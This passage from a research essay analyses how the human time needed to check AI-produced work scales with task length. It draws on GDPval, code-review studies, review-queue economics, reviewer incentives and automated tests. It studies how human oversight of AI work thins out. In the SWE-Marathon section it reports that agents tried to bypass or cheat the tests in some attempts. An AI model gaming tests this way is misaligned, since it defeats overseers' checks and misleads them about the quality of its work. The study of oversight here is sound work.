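Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a general argument for why b might be no lower than 1. The starting point is a common experience among people who work with coding agents, that twice the task still means about twice the human effort. Liang models a task as a sequence of E small decisions. The size of the output grows in proportion to E, and any meaningful check has to inspect at least some fraction of it. The human effort needed for verification is therefore at least

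c × E,

where c is a positive constant that depends on how far the person trusts the AI system. A better system can lower c, perhaps by a lot, but effort still doubles when the number of decisions doubles.

In the model, verification is one of four kinds of human effort, along with specifying what the person wants, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces. Liang assumes that each grows in proportion to the task, and concludes that total human effort either does the same or, if the AI system can handle everything, drops to a constant. The model has no middle range in which total effort grows with the task but more slowly.

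Liang acknowledges that the model assumes this proportionality. The paper's simulations give exponents between 0.999 and 1.004, but each simulated decision adds a fixed verification cost, so no other result was possible. The studies that Liang cites as consistent with the model measure outcomes such as whether developers worked faster with AI or how often agents solved different sets of problems. None of them compares the time needed to check tasks of different lengths. The useful part of the model for estimating b is its list of assumptions, which shows what would have to be true for b to fall below 1.

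The first assumption is that a check has to inspect a fixed share of the output. Whether this holds depends on what the expert wants to know. If the expert wants to know how common errors are, a random sample of 300 decisions is about as informative for a task of 100,000 decisions as for one of 1,000, so b is 0. But if one wrong decision could ruin the work, a sample of 300 has a 30% chance of including it in the smaller task and a 0.3% chance in the larger one. To keep the chance at 30%, the expert has to inspect a hundred times as many decisions. Liang's bound therefore holds for finding rare, serious errors, but not for estimating average quality.

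Automated checks can also break the assumption. Liang accepts that tests and formal proofs could reduce human verification to a constant amount, and replies that people would still have to specify what they want. That is a good reason to expect total human effort to keep growing, but specification is separate from verification, so a task could have a b close to 0 and still require a lot of human work at the start. Some of the difficulty of checking may move into specification, because somebody has to decide what the tests should cover.

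Trusting the system is a harder way to avoid checking. Liang argues that a person could stop inspecting the work of a perfectly trusted system, but that learning how much trust is justified takes experience in proportion to the size of the task. An organisation can apply that experience to many later tasks instead of gathering it again each time, but only if those tasks resemble the ones it audited. A good record on one-day tasks doesn't establish that a system is reliable on tasks that take a month.

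The most important gap for estimating the checking exponent b is that Liang counts decisions, while b concerns hours of expert work. The two can grow at different rates because much of the time spent on difficult work goes into attempts that don't appear in the result. A mathematician may abandon twenty approaches before finding a proof, but the reader only has to check the proof. Suppose half the hours in a ten-hour task go into work that survives in the final product, but only a tenth do in a thousand-hour task. The surviving work grows from 5 hours to 100, a factor of 20, while task length grows by a factor of 100. If checking time is proportional to the surviving work, b is 0.65, even though the expert inspects every decision in the output.

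This probably explains much of the difference between fields. Where people spend most of their time searching for something that works, the product is small compared with the effort behind it, and the advantage of checking should grow with task length. In work such as preparing accounts or coding survey responses, most of the time goes into steps that all end up in the product, so b should be closer to 1. When the verdict depends on abandoned work, the expert has to check that too. For example, an expert who has to confirm that a report recommends the best of twenty suppliers can't rely only on the pages about the winner.

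Liang also treats decisions as roughly independent. If they form a hierarchy, one high-level instruction can settle many smaller decisions, and Liang allows that this could slow the growth of human effort. But dependence between decisions can also make checking effort grow faster, because parts of a program that each work correctly may fail together, so the reviewer has to check combinations as well as parts. Liang's bound is a minimum, so b could also be above 1.

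If each step of a task has a 99% chance of success, a hundred-step task succeeds 37% of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person has to check it every 22 steps, or about five times in the task. Liang concludes that the number of checkpoints grows in proportion to task length. This is correct for a given AI system, but people give longer tasks to better systems. With 99.9% reliability per step, a person has to check only every 223 steps, so a thousand-step task also needs about five checkpoints.

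If reliability improves fast enough, the number of interventions can therefore stay constant as tasks get longer. But each checkpoint now covers ten times as much work, so if the person has to inspect all of it, total review time is still ten times as long and b is still 1. Somebody who counts how often an AI system needs help could easily mistake its growing independence for a drop in checking time.

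Checking a single number can be quick even for a long project, but it can miss requirements that nobody stated. Liang's example is a request to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The income is easy to check in the accounts, but the person who asked would probably object to an app that is barely legal or that collapses after six months. People often discover such requirements only when they see a proposal that violates them. The more decisions a project involves, the more of these requirements it can violate, and checking the income covers none of them.

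### What GDPval can contribute

GDPval is one of the few sources with measured times for both production and review across many professions. Its averages give the human cost ratio of 27% from the first section, and hence a largest possible speed-up of 404/109, or 3.7. Lijo calculates 3.6 for GPT-5 by including the few minutes the system takes to run. More generally, the limit is

H/(P + L + V),

where P is the time spent on instructions, L the time spent waiting and V the time spent checking. Lijo describes this as a form of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job which can't be accelerated limits the speed-up of the whole. An AI system that made no mistakes would still not get past the limit as long as experts reviewed every deliverable in full.

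Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that GPT-5 produced deliverables 90 times as fast as the professionals, but review and rework reduce the speedup to the 1.12 times given in the first section. Claims that AI systems are about a hundred times faster than experts leave out the time spent on review.

The ratio of 27% is uncertain. The study's summary table gives a mean task length of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, but the cost analysis uses 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours. Using the longer figure would lower the ratio to 19% and raise the limit to 5.2. Professionals also reported their own completion times, which other experts validated, while software recorded the review times. If the professionals overestimated their times, the true ratio is higher.

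The review time doesn't quite match an ordinary check either. Graders ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and the 109 minutes are the average for a grader's first time seeing each task, including reading the request and the reference files. A manager who had set the task would already know some of this and would have only one deliverable to read. But a grader can prefer one deliverable to another without checking every figure in either.

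Even a perfect average couldn't determine b, because the equation 109 = a × 404ᵇ has two unknowns, and for every b there is an a that fits. Separating them requires review times for tasks of different lengths. The GDPval tasks would be suitable because they range from half an hour to 100 hours, with a quarter taking less than 2.4 hours and a quarter more than 10. If we require the curve to pass through the two averages, the predicted review times for these tasks differ clearly depending on b.

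| Checking exponent (b) | Predicted review time, 2.4-hour task | Predicted review time, 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 min | 133 min |
| 1 | 39 min | 162 min |
| 1.5 | 23 min | 197 min |

The study's appendix on task length reports how often AI deliverables won, but not how long graders took. The software logged grading times for individual tasks, so the researchers could presumably estimate an exponent for how grading time grows with task length.

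That exponent would describe how long graders chose to spend, which may grow more slowly than the time they needed. The difference was large in the code-review experiment by Baum and colleagues, in which developers searched for planted defects in one small code change and two large ones. The large changes were 4.8 and 6.9 times as complex as the small one. Developers spent 3.0 and 3.4 times as long reviewing them, which gives exponents of 0.7 and 0.6. But the estimated κ, and with it the required review time, was 5.5 and 6.2 times as large, which gives exponents of 1.1 and 0.9.

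The planted defects in that experiment show that the time required for checking grew about as fast as the code's complexity. The time logs alone would have suggested that checking has a growing advantage on more complex work. Three code changes are too few to establish a value of b, and code complexity is only a rough substitute for writing time. Still, the experiment is more direct evidence about human reviewers than the theoretical arguments, and it suggests an exponent near 1 for code review without special tools.

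### Agreement between experts

The graders' 71% agreement in GDPval is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Each grader gave the AI deliverable a score of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie or 0 for a loss. Agreement was 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, so a win and a tie counted as half an agreement. Two graders who chose between a win and a loss by tossing coins would average 50% on this measure.

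A second round of ratings gave similar results. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's work and asked other experts how serious the failures were. In about 23% of these ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's deliverable was better. In about 29%, the expert called it bad or catastrophic. In most of the rest, the expert considered it acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

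Agreement was highest for the less capable AI systems, whose work graders could more easily tell apart from a professional's. We would expect this if better AI work is harder to judge, but it also has a harmless explanation. When two deliverables are almost equally good, experts will often disagree about which is better, and the choice matters little. Low agreement would be a warning sign if experts disagreed about whether a deliverable contained a serious error, but their preferences between two deliverables don't show whether they did.

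Disagreement among experts affects how well b can be measured for this kind of work. Measuring required review time assumes some agreement about what counts as an error. If experts still disagree after as much time as they want, more time won't settle the verdict, and by that standard the work has no finite required review time. Professional tasks that depend heavily on taste may not have a checking exponent, although parts of them, such as the arithmetic in a budget, do.

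### Long tasks that remain easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, distinguished in 2026 between massive tasks that are easy to verify and massive tasks that are not. The exponent b therefore differs among long tasks. If an AI system translates a large program into another programming language, and the old program came with thorough tests, an expert can run the tests and read the results in about an hour, whether the translation would have taken a person a month or two years. For the behaviour that the tests cover, b is close to 0. A plan for a new research programme could take just as long to prepare, but no test can replace reading it, and the best evidence of its quality may arrive only years later.

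Most long tasks have some properties of each kind. The translated program should also be secure and easy for people to maintain, and the old tests may cover neither. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that a single property can be enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and it is hard to verify, even when most other properties are easy to check. The argument concerns very dangerous AI systems, but a milder version applies to ordinary work. For example, an expert can't approve a bridge design without checking whether the bridge will stand, even if they have checked everything else.

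The total review time is the sum of the times needed to check each property that matters. As tasks get longer, the property with the largest exponent eventually accounts for most of the total. For example, checking a job might take one hour to run tests, whatever the job's length, plus 5% of the task length to read the parts that the tests don't cover.

| Task length | Required review time | Human cost ratio | Exponent measured from the row above |
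|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.2 hours | 0.30 | – |
| 40 hours | 3 hours | 0.075 | 0.40 |
| 400 hours | 21 hours | 0.053 | 0.85 |

A researcher who measured only the first two rows would find an exponent of 0.40 and predict 7.5 hours of review for the longest task, which actually takes 21 hours. The exponent rises with task length because reading the part of the work that needs it takes a small share of checking time on short tasks and almost all of it on long ones. In this example, the ratio of checking time to production time falls and levels off at 5%. If checking some property also required comparing the parts of the work with each other, the ratio would eventually rise.

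An estimate of b from short tasks is thus more likely to be too low than too high when part of the check takes a fixed amount of time. It is also likely to be imprecise. If a researcher can measure required review time at two task lengths with a standard error of about 25% each, the standard error of b is about 0.15 when one task is ten times as long as the other. If it is only twice as long, the standard error is about 0.5, which is too large to tell whether the advantage of checking over production grows or shrinks with task length. A good measurement would need planted errors of the same kinds in tasks from a few hours to a few hundred, and reviewers with enough time to find them. The value of b matters most for long tasks, where measuring it also takes the most time. At a checking-to-production ratio of 0.27, one careful check of a 400-hour task would take 108 hours, and the researcher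 would need many such checks.

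## Cheap generation and the review time left for each item

Expert accuracy can fall even if no piece of work becomes harder to check, because the time each piece gets depends on how many others are waiting. If a team has T hours for reviewing and N items to review, the average actual review time is

T/N.

Cheaper generation increases the number of items to review (N). Unless total review time (T) grows just as fast, each item gets less time, even though the time it needs and its human cost ratio haven't changed.

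Suppose a team has 100 hours a week to review AI-written briefs. One brief in ten contains an error, and the mean time to find it (κ) is 5 minutes. The table uses the exponential detection curve.

| Briefs per week | Minutes per brief | Share of errors caught | Errors that escape per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 | 91% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 70% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 45% | 110 |

When output doubles, more than six times as many errors escape, because there are twice as many errors and reviewers miss 30% of them instead of 9%. On this curve, halving the review time per item makes the new miss rate the square root of the old one. A team that caught 99% of errors would still catch 90%, but one that caught 75% would catch only 50%.

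A more accurate AI system can make up for the shorter review time. With 1,000 briefs a week, the share of briefs that go out with an error stays the same if the system's error rate falls from 10% to 3%. The error rate has to fall to 1.5% to keep the weekly number of those briefs the same.

The team could also divide its time unequally. If it reviews half of the 1,000 briefs for 12 minutes each and approves the rest unread, it catches 45% of the errors, fewer than if it gave every brief 6 minutes. But if it can pick out the half that contains 90% of the errors, it catches 82%. Reviewing fewer briefs for longer is therefore better only when reviewers can tell in advance which ones are likely to contain errors.

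Patent offices provide some direct evidence that shorter reviews lead to more false acceptances. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners whose promotions reduce the hours they get for each application. After a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average, even though the examiners have presumably gained experience.

Hiring more reviewers raises T, but this helps only temporarily if the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that at 30% annual growth, doubling review capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. The calculation doesn't apply if capacity grows by a similar percentage each year, which might be possible if AI tools speed up reviewing as much as they speed up writing.

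### How fast the queue can grow

Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe office workers who use AI to generate plausible 50-page reports in 15 to 30 minutes. Experts then spend hours reading and correcting each one. Tate and Yang say the person who drafted a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed these shares. They base this on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations, and did not measure anyone's time.

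The shares of time spent on writing and review could have reversed without any report taking longer to check. If a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to half an hour, review rises from 20% to 80% of the total time but still takes two hours. The writer can now produce sixteen reports in eight hours, and these need 32 hours of review.

GDPval's machine cost ratio for GPT-5, 113 in money, came from human graders. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides another measurement, for misinformation. Seven AI models wrote 5,880 false or misleading news articles, and an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, did the fact-checking. For the articles that looked most demanding to verify, having the agent check them cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them.

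These figures compare the costs of two machines, so they don't measure the expert time that sound verdicts would take. Some claims cited real institutions, but the agent couldn't verify them without consulting an expert or seeing private data, so a sound check would have cost more than the agent spent. The articles can also take reviewers' time away from other work. Fact-checkers choose what to investigate partly by how harmful and credible an article looks, and the AI models could produce articles that scored highly on both.

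### Quality, throughput and delay

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that discussions of oversight focus too much on AI actions that no human could ever understand. He thinks the more common problem will be actions that people could understand with enough time, but that are too numerous to review so closely. The people running an AI project have to decide how much human labour to devote to each action, and that amount determines how subtle a problem reviewers can detect.

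A project with a fixed budget can improve the quality of its verdicts only by producing fewer of them. In 1,000 hours, experts can judge 100,000 actions for 36 seconds each or 1,000 actions for an hour each. If the project uses the verdicts to train an AI system, the better choice depends on how much the system learns from each one. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples, developers may do best to train them on far fewer and much more expensive judgements than they use now. Developers can choose how many outputs to judge, so an AI system's total output doesn't determine the review time per item in training.

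Reviewers have less choice with deployed work, because any action they don't examine may still have consequences. They can protect accuracy by keeping their standards and letting a queue build up, but Shlegeris points out that AI agents may then sit idle while they wait for approval. Pressure to shorten the queue reduces the time reviewers spend on each item.

### When skipping the check pays

The model by Catalini and colleagues offers an economic reason why a firm might not buy more reviewer hours when its output grows. It assigns two costs to each task. The cost to automate is

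c_A = 𝓗/(K × A),

where 𝓗 is the complexity of what has to be measured to do the task, K is computing power and A is the available knowledge, both public and private. The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t/S,

where t is the *feedback latency*, meaning the time until the outcome reveals whether the work was right. S is the verifier's experience, and w is the wage that this experience commands. Doubling the computing power halves the cost to automate every task but leaves the cost to verify unchanged.

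Catalini and colleagues define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks whose cost to automate (c_A) is below the human wage, minus the share whose cost for a human to verify (c_H) is below the firm's verification budget. They expect the gap to widen as computing power grows.

Leaving AI work unchecked can be the cheapest option for a firm, as an example with invented losses shows. Suppose an expert charges $361 to do a task and $86 to check an AI draft, as in GDPval, and one draft in ten contains an error. Each error that escapes costs the firm $200 and its customers $1,800. For simplicity, the expert makes no mistakes and catches every error when checking.

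| The firm's expected cost | If an AI draft costs $350 | If an AI draft costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert does the task | $361 | $361 |
| AI draft, checked | $436 | $87 |
| AI draft, unchecked | $370 | $21 |

When an AI draft costs $350, the firm hires the expert. When the price falls to $1, the firm switches directly to unchecked AI work, although the check costs the same as before. With customers' losses included, an unchecked draft now costs $201 on average and a checked one $87. The firm would pay for the check if it had to compensate its customers, which is why Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules.

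The formula for the cost to verify is less useful for predicting expert accuracy, because it leaves out how long a check takes. A thousand figures that an expert can look up in public records have a short feedback latency but may take days to check. An investment recommendation may take ten minutes to read, but its outcome remains unknown for years. Catalini and colleagues intend this, because they count the whole period in which a mistake could go undetected as part of the cost. But their formula doesn't show whether longer tasks become harder to check, which depends on the checking exponent.

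The formula also omits the number of items in the queue. Catalini and colleagues recognise that a person who can judge one agent's work may be unable to judge the work of a hundred agents running at once. But in the formula, adding agents can raise the cost of verifying a task only by making experienced verifiers scarcer and raising their wages. If a verifier with twice the experience needs half the time but charges three times as much per hour, verification becomes 50% more expensive.

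The measurability gap can also make automation look safer than it is. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can affordably verify 60%. The gap is zero, but if people can affordably verify only half of the tasks AI can do, 30% of all tasks could be automated without being checked. Catalini and colleagues use the term "verifiable share" for the tasks that AI can cheaply do and people can affordably verify, and this share is a better measure of risk than the gap.

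Experts learn to judge work partly by doing it, so if AI takes over the tasks of junior staff, fewer people become capable reviewers. The model predicts that T, the supply of reviewer hours, could then fall while N rises. This would take years to have much effect, and the paper proposes simulated practice as a remedy. The paper defines the two costs but gives no measured values for them, so the model can't be used to predict when the gap will become dangerous.

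### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. (Merging a pull request adds the proposed change to the company's code.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

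By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, partly because more developers were contributing, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before the rise in volume | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
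| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Multiplying the shares by the growth in volume suggests that reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so the total amount of careful human review did not fall. The number of reviewers grew by roughly the same factor. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. We would expect this pattern if each reviewer has a fixed amount of time for careful reading, regardless of how many pull requests there are.

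He and colleagues did not measure how many minutes reviewers spent, so we can't use the detection curve to estimate the share of errors caught from these figures. A reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read the code thoroughly. There is also some evidence that reviewers did not become less careful in general. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. But by the end about 90% of pull requests had this label, so the comparison is of little use for judging how review changed across all pull requests.

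The company accepted fewer careful reviews to avoid a longer delay. The 90th percentile of time taken by merged pull requests reached 66 hours in 2025 and later fell. Among pull requests that received a human review with comments, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The overall figure fell because more pull requests bypassed careful review.

### Whether reverts would reveal worse review

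The company's merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change, usually because the change caused a problem. He and his colleagues take the flat rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out hidden defects, incidents or code that is harder to maintain.

A merge rate is a poor measure of review quality, because reviewers who approve everything produce a high one. A revert rate is better evidence, but it captures an error only if somebody notices it after the merge, traces it to the change, and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Suppose review used to miss errors in 0.9% of all pull requests and now misses them in 3%, as in the example with 500 and 1,000 briefs. If developers revert one in ten of these faulty changes, and another 1.5% of pull requests are reverted for unrelated reasons, the revert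 rate rises only from 1.6% to 1.8%. A threefold rise in missed errors would be easy to overlook in the revert rate, especially if AI tools also made other reverts less common.

The test is even weaker because some problems take a long time to discover. The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, so many of these changes had been in use for only a few months when the study ended. A security flaw or a confusing design can go unnoticed for much longer.

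The evidence from bug fixes is more ambiguous. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened an estimated 2.6 times as many pull requests for bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many of all kinds. This could mean that AI-written code has more bugs, or that developers finally had time to fix old ones. To distinguish these explanations, He and colleagues checked what developers did in the week after their changes were merged. After AI-written changes, developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the company's code 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seemed busier in general. The test doesn't show whether a fix corrected the earlier change, and it misses errors that someone else repaired.

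A more direct test would take serious defects found later and check how much human attention the faulty changes had received. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal for reviewing past oversight this way and also recording how long each defect took to discover. They note that these measures would reveal a loss of attention only after a delay. An organisation could get earlier results by having experts re-examine a random sample of approved changes without a time limit.

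### More code and fewer comments per line

Human reviewers in open-source AI projects are also giving code less attention. Bodkin and colleagues analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from 224 organisations. From early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, code submitted per regular contributor rose by a median of 183%. Over about the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 level on pull requests without detected AI use, and to 36% on those with detected AI use.

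With 2.83 times as much code and 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments would be about 1.3 times as high. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different sets of contributors. But as at the software company, human effort seems to have grown a little while the volume of code grew much more. Comments per line have the same weakness as defects per line in the Cisco study, since they fall automatically when changes get longer. AI-written code might also give reviewers fewer minor style issues to mention.

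The share of pull requests that received a formal human review was more stable, staying near 80% for those without detected AI use. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, often with automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% later. The later figure was about 40% when Bodkin and colleagues counted only projects active throughout.

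Other studies of open-source projects differ widely on how often AI-written changes go unreviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI tool had no review or comment from anyone else. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median project merged almost nothing without review, whether an agent or a person had written it. Both results can be true if a minority of very active projects skip most reviews, because such projects dominate a count of pull requests but barely affect the median.

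Projects that skip reviews also seem to be selective. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the projects that merged some changes without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. If maintainers judge the risks correctly, this saves time with little loss of accuracy. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than those by people. Review time is therefore not short everywhere, and the shortage seems worst where a few accounts produce a very large volume of changes.

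### Code that never ships

Much of the additional output may never reach the final check. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI. By the time developers had adopted autonomous coding agents, commits (saved changes to code) had risen by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not.

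Demirer and colleagues attribute this difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that it is hard to replace one with the other. In a standard production function with this elasticity and equal weights on the two inputs, even unlimited AI effort raises output by only 26% if human effort stays fixed. (The equal weights are an assumption made here to illustrate the estimate.)

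Review is probably one of these bottlenecks, but others, such as testing and deciding what to build, could produce the same pattern. Code authors also have limited time. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a report from Google that an author spends about an hour guiding an average change through review. At that rate, 44 pull requests a month would take more than a quarter of a full-time job.

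A review bottleneck can be a good sign for accuracy. If reviewers refuse to hurry, additional code waits or is discarded, and the time they spend on each release doesn't have to fall in proportion to the growth in code. With fixed reviewer hours, 30% more releases would reduce the time per release by 23%, while 180% more commits would reduce the time per commit by 64%. The actual reduction depends on how much of the new code ends up in releases. If all of it does, each release contains more than twice as many commits as before, and reviewers have far less time for each commit. They lose little time if developers throw away most of the additional commits. Bhati cites another study in which only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits, so developers discard a lot before anyone else reviews it.

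These results contradict the prediction that easier generation leads to the release of a flood of unchecked products. They don't rule out worse checks on released work, because Demirer and colleagues measured releases and usage rather than errors.

### Rare errors and the price of vigilance

Better AI systems make fewer errors per item, which offsets part of the growth in volume. But reviewers also check less when errors are rare, as *Flow-by-Flow* notes. This can be rational, as it is in Lijo's model. Separately, human inspectors tend to miss rare targets, which can lower the share of errors they catch even if the time per item stays the same.

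One possible explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm when nearly all alarms have turned out to be false. In signal detection theory, this is a change in the reviewer's criterion, not their sensitivity. The stricter criterion would also reduce false rejections, so the share of correct verdicts could rise while the reviewer catches fewer of the remaining errors. It is uncertain whether the effect is as strong for experts reading AI-written reports as for people inspecting images or products.

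The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that firms must pay reviewers sharply more to guarantee consistent checking as AI errors become rarer, because reviewers have to make an effort to check outputs that are almost always correct. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

A simple model, which is not taken from their paper, can illustrate the problem. Suppose that a firm can't observe whether a reviewer checks a draft. It pays the reviewer an amount P if the finished work turns out to be sound and nothing if it fails. A full check costs the reviewer effort e and catches every error. If the AI system makes an error with probability q, a reviewer who doesn't check still gets paid with probability 1 − q. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

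P − e ≥ (1 − q)P, or P ≥ e/q.

For the 27-minute check in Lijo's experiment, the firm has to offer the equivalent of 270 minutes' pay per draft when the error rate is 10%, and 2,700 minutes' pay when it is 1%. If the firm loses 600 minutes to each escaped error, as in that experiment, the check is worth buying only when the error rate is above 21%. The threshold would be 4.5% if the firm paid only for the 27 minutes.

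This model is deliberately extreme. Many reviewers check because of professional pride or fear of blame, and a firm can often observe some of their work. The firm could also pay for each error found, and then the average payment per draft wouldn't have to rise as errors became rarer. But reviewers would then have a reason to report errors that aren't there, so the firm would need a way to confirm them. Planting known errors in some drafts would help the firm do this and would keep errors from becoming too rare.

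Bastani and Cachon suggest that a firm may respond to the cost of keeping people vigilant by delaying the adoption of better AI, relying on the AI alone, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They find that it helps if a system is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look. For the same average error rate, reviewers can spend more time on each item from the weak tasks, where errors are more common.

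AI laboratories already depend on supervisors who look mainly for exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code. He says Anthropic is at a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviews check the work and people step in only when something seems wrong. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks "at raw code anymore". These are individual accounts, but both describe oversight in which most items get no human review time.

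Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how often people intervene in their agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such figures don't show whether anyone inspected or understood the work. The number of interventions depends on both the error rate and the share of errors that people notice, so it can fall because agents make fewer errors or because people miss more of them. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10% of its tasks and supervisors catch 90% of them. They intervene in 9% of tasks, and 1% go through with an error. If the error rate then halves but supervisors catch only 45% of errors, they intervene in about 2% of tasks, and nearly 3% go through with an error. Judged by interventions, the agent would seem four times as reliable, even though almost three times as many tasks would go through with an error.

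## Tools that make AI work cheaper to check

When reviewer hours can't keep pace with AI output, reviewers can still stay accurate if each item takes less time to check. Some tools lower κ, the average time it takes to find an error, by showing the reviewer where to look. Others check part of the work automatically, so the expert has less to read. How much time they save depends on what is left for the expert to judge.

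### Automated tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared test results with human judgments. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade solutions to real software problems. Most of the patches had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

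Maintainers' verdicts are noisy, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68 and concluded that maintainers would accept roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. (The averages METR gives imply 39% before this adjustment and 58% after.) Maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the problem.

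The tests still saved a lot of reading. On the same averages, about 58% of AI patches passed the tests, and maintainers would have accepted about 23% of all AI patches before the adjustment. A maintainer who read every patch would review 4.4 for each one accepted, compared with 2.5 for a maintainer who read only those that passed. This assumes that patches that fail the tests are bad. In a small check, METR found a valid patch among the failures for only one of 27 problems.

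A maintainer must still judge everything the tests don't cover, including whether other people will be able to work with the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also raises the more basic question of whether the tests ran on the version awaiting approval.

METR's result doesn't show the limit of what AI agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The patches were also short; the human-written ones changed about 17 lines on average. The maintainers recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves. A human cost ratio could be calculated from these times, but METR gives no results for either.

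### Tests for months of work

Tests can also judge very long tasks, provided somebody has built the tests. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks, most of them in software engineering, that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running applications on many machines, in another programming language, and about 3,600 tests check the result. Another is to rebuild a tool for Java programmers, which is checked by 68,186 comparisons with the existing tool. The researchers ran 13 combinations of agent and model five times on each task. No combination solved more than 30% of the tasks, and nobody had to read the 1,300 attempts to find this out.

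Experts spent their effort preparing the tasks. The task writers supplied visible and hidden tests and a working solution, and an adversarial AI agent looked for ways to pass without doing the work. If preparing one task took 200 hours, that would come to about three hours per verdict over the 65 attempts at that task. A firm that needs the program only once would spend all 200 hours on a single verdict, although it could reuse the tests whenever the program changed. Preparation takes the least work when the new program replaces an old one, because the old program supplies the expected answers.

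Somebody also has to judge whether an agent could pass the tests by cheating. Agents appeared to start cheating in 13.8% of the attempts, and in 10.2% they clearly tried to bypass the tests in the work they submitted. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these submissions. But the audit could find only cheating that left traces, so Desai and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds.

Agents could test their work more before handing it over. Of 526 failures that the researchers attributed to the agents, nearly all showed signs that better testing might have exposed the defect. If agents caught more of these defects, fewer faulty drafts would reach a reviewer.

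### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every case, not just the inputs somebody chose to test. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as computer code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true, unless the checker has a bug or someone added an extra assumption. An expert doesn't have to read the proof, however long it is, to know that the theorem is true.

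The expert still has to read the theorem and confirm that the definitions have their usual meaning, that the conditions can be met, and that the conclusion answers the original question. A proof checker would accept a proof that every odd number divisible by 4 is a perfect square, because no such numbers exist. Real mistakes of this kind are harder to notice, since they may be in a definition several layers below the theorem.

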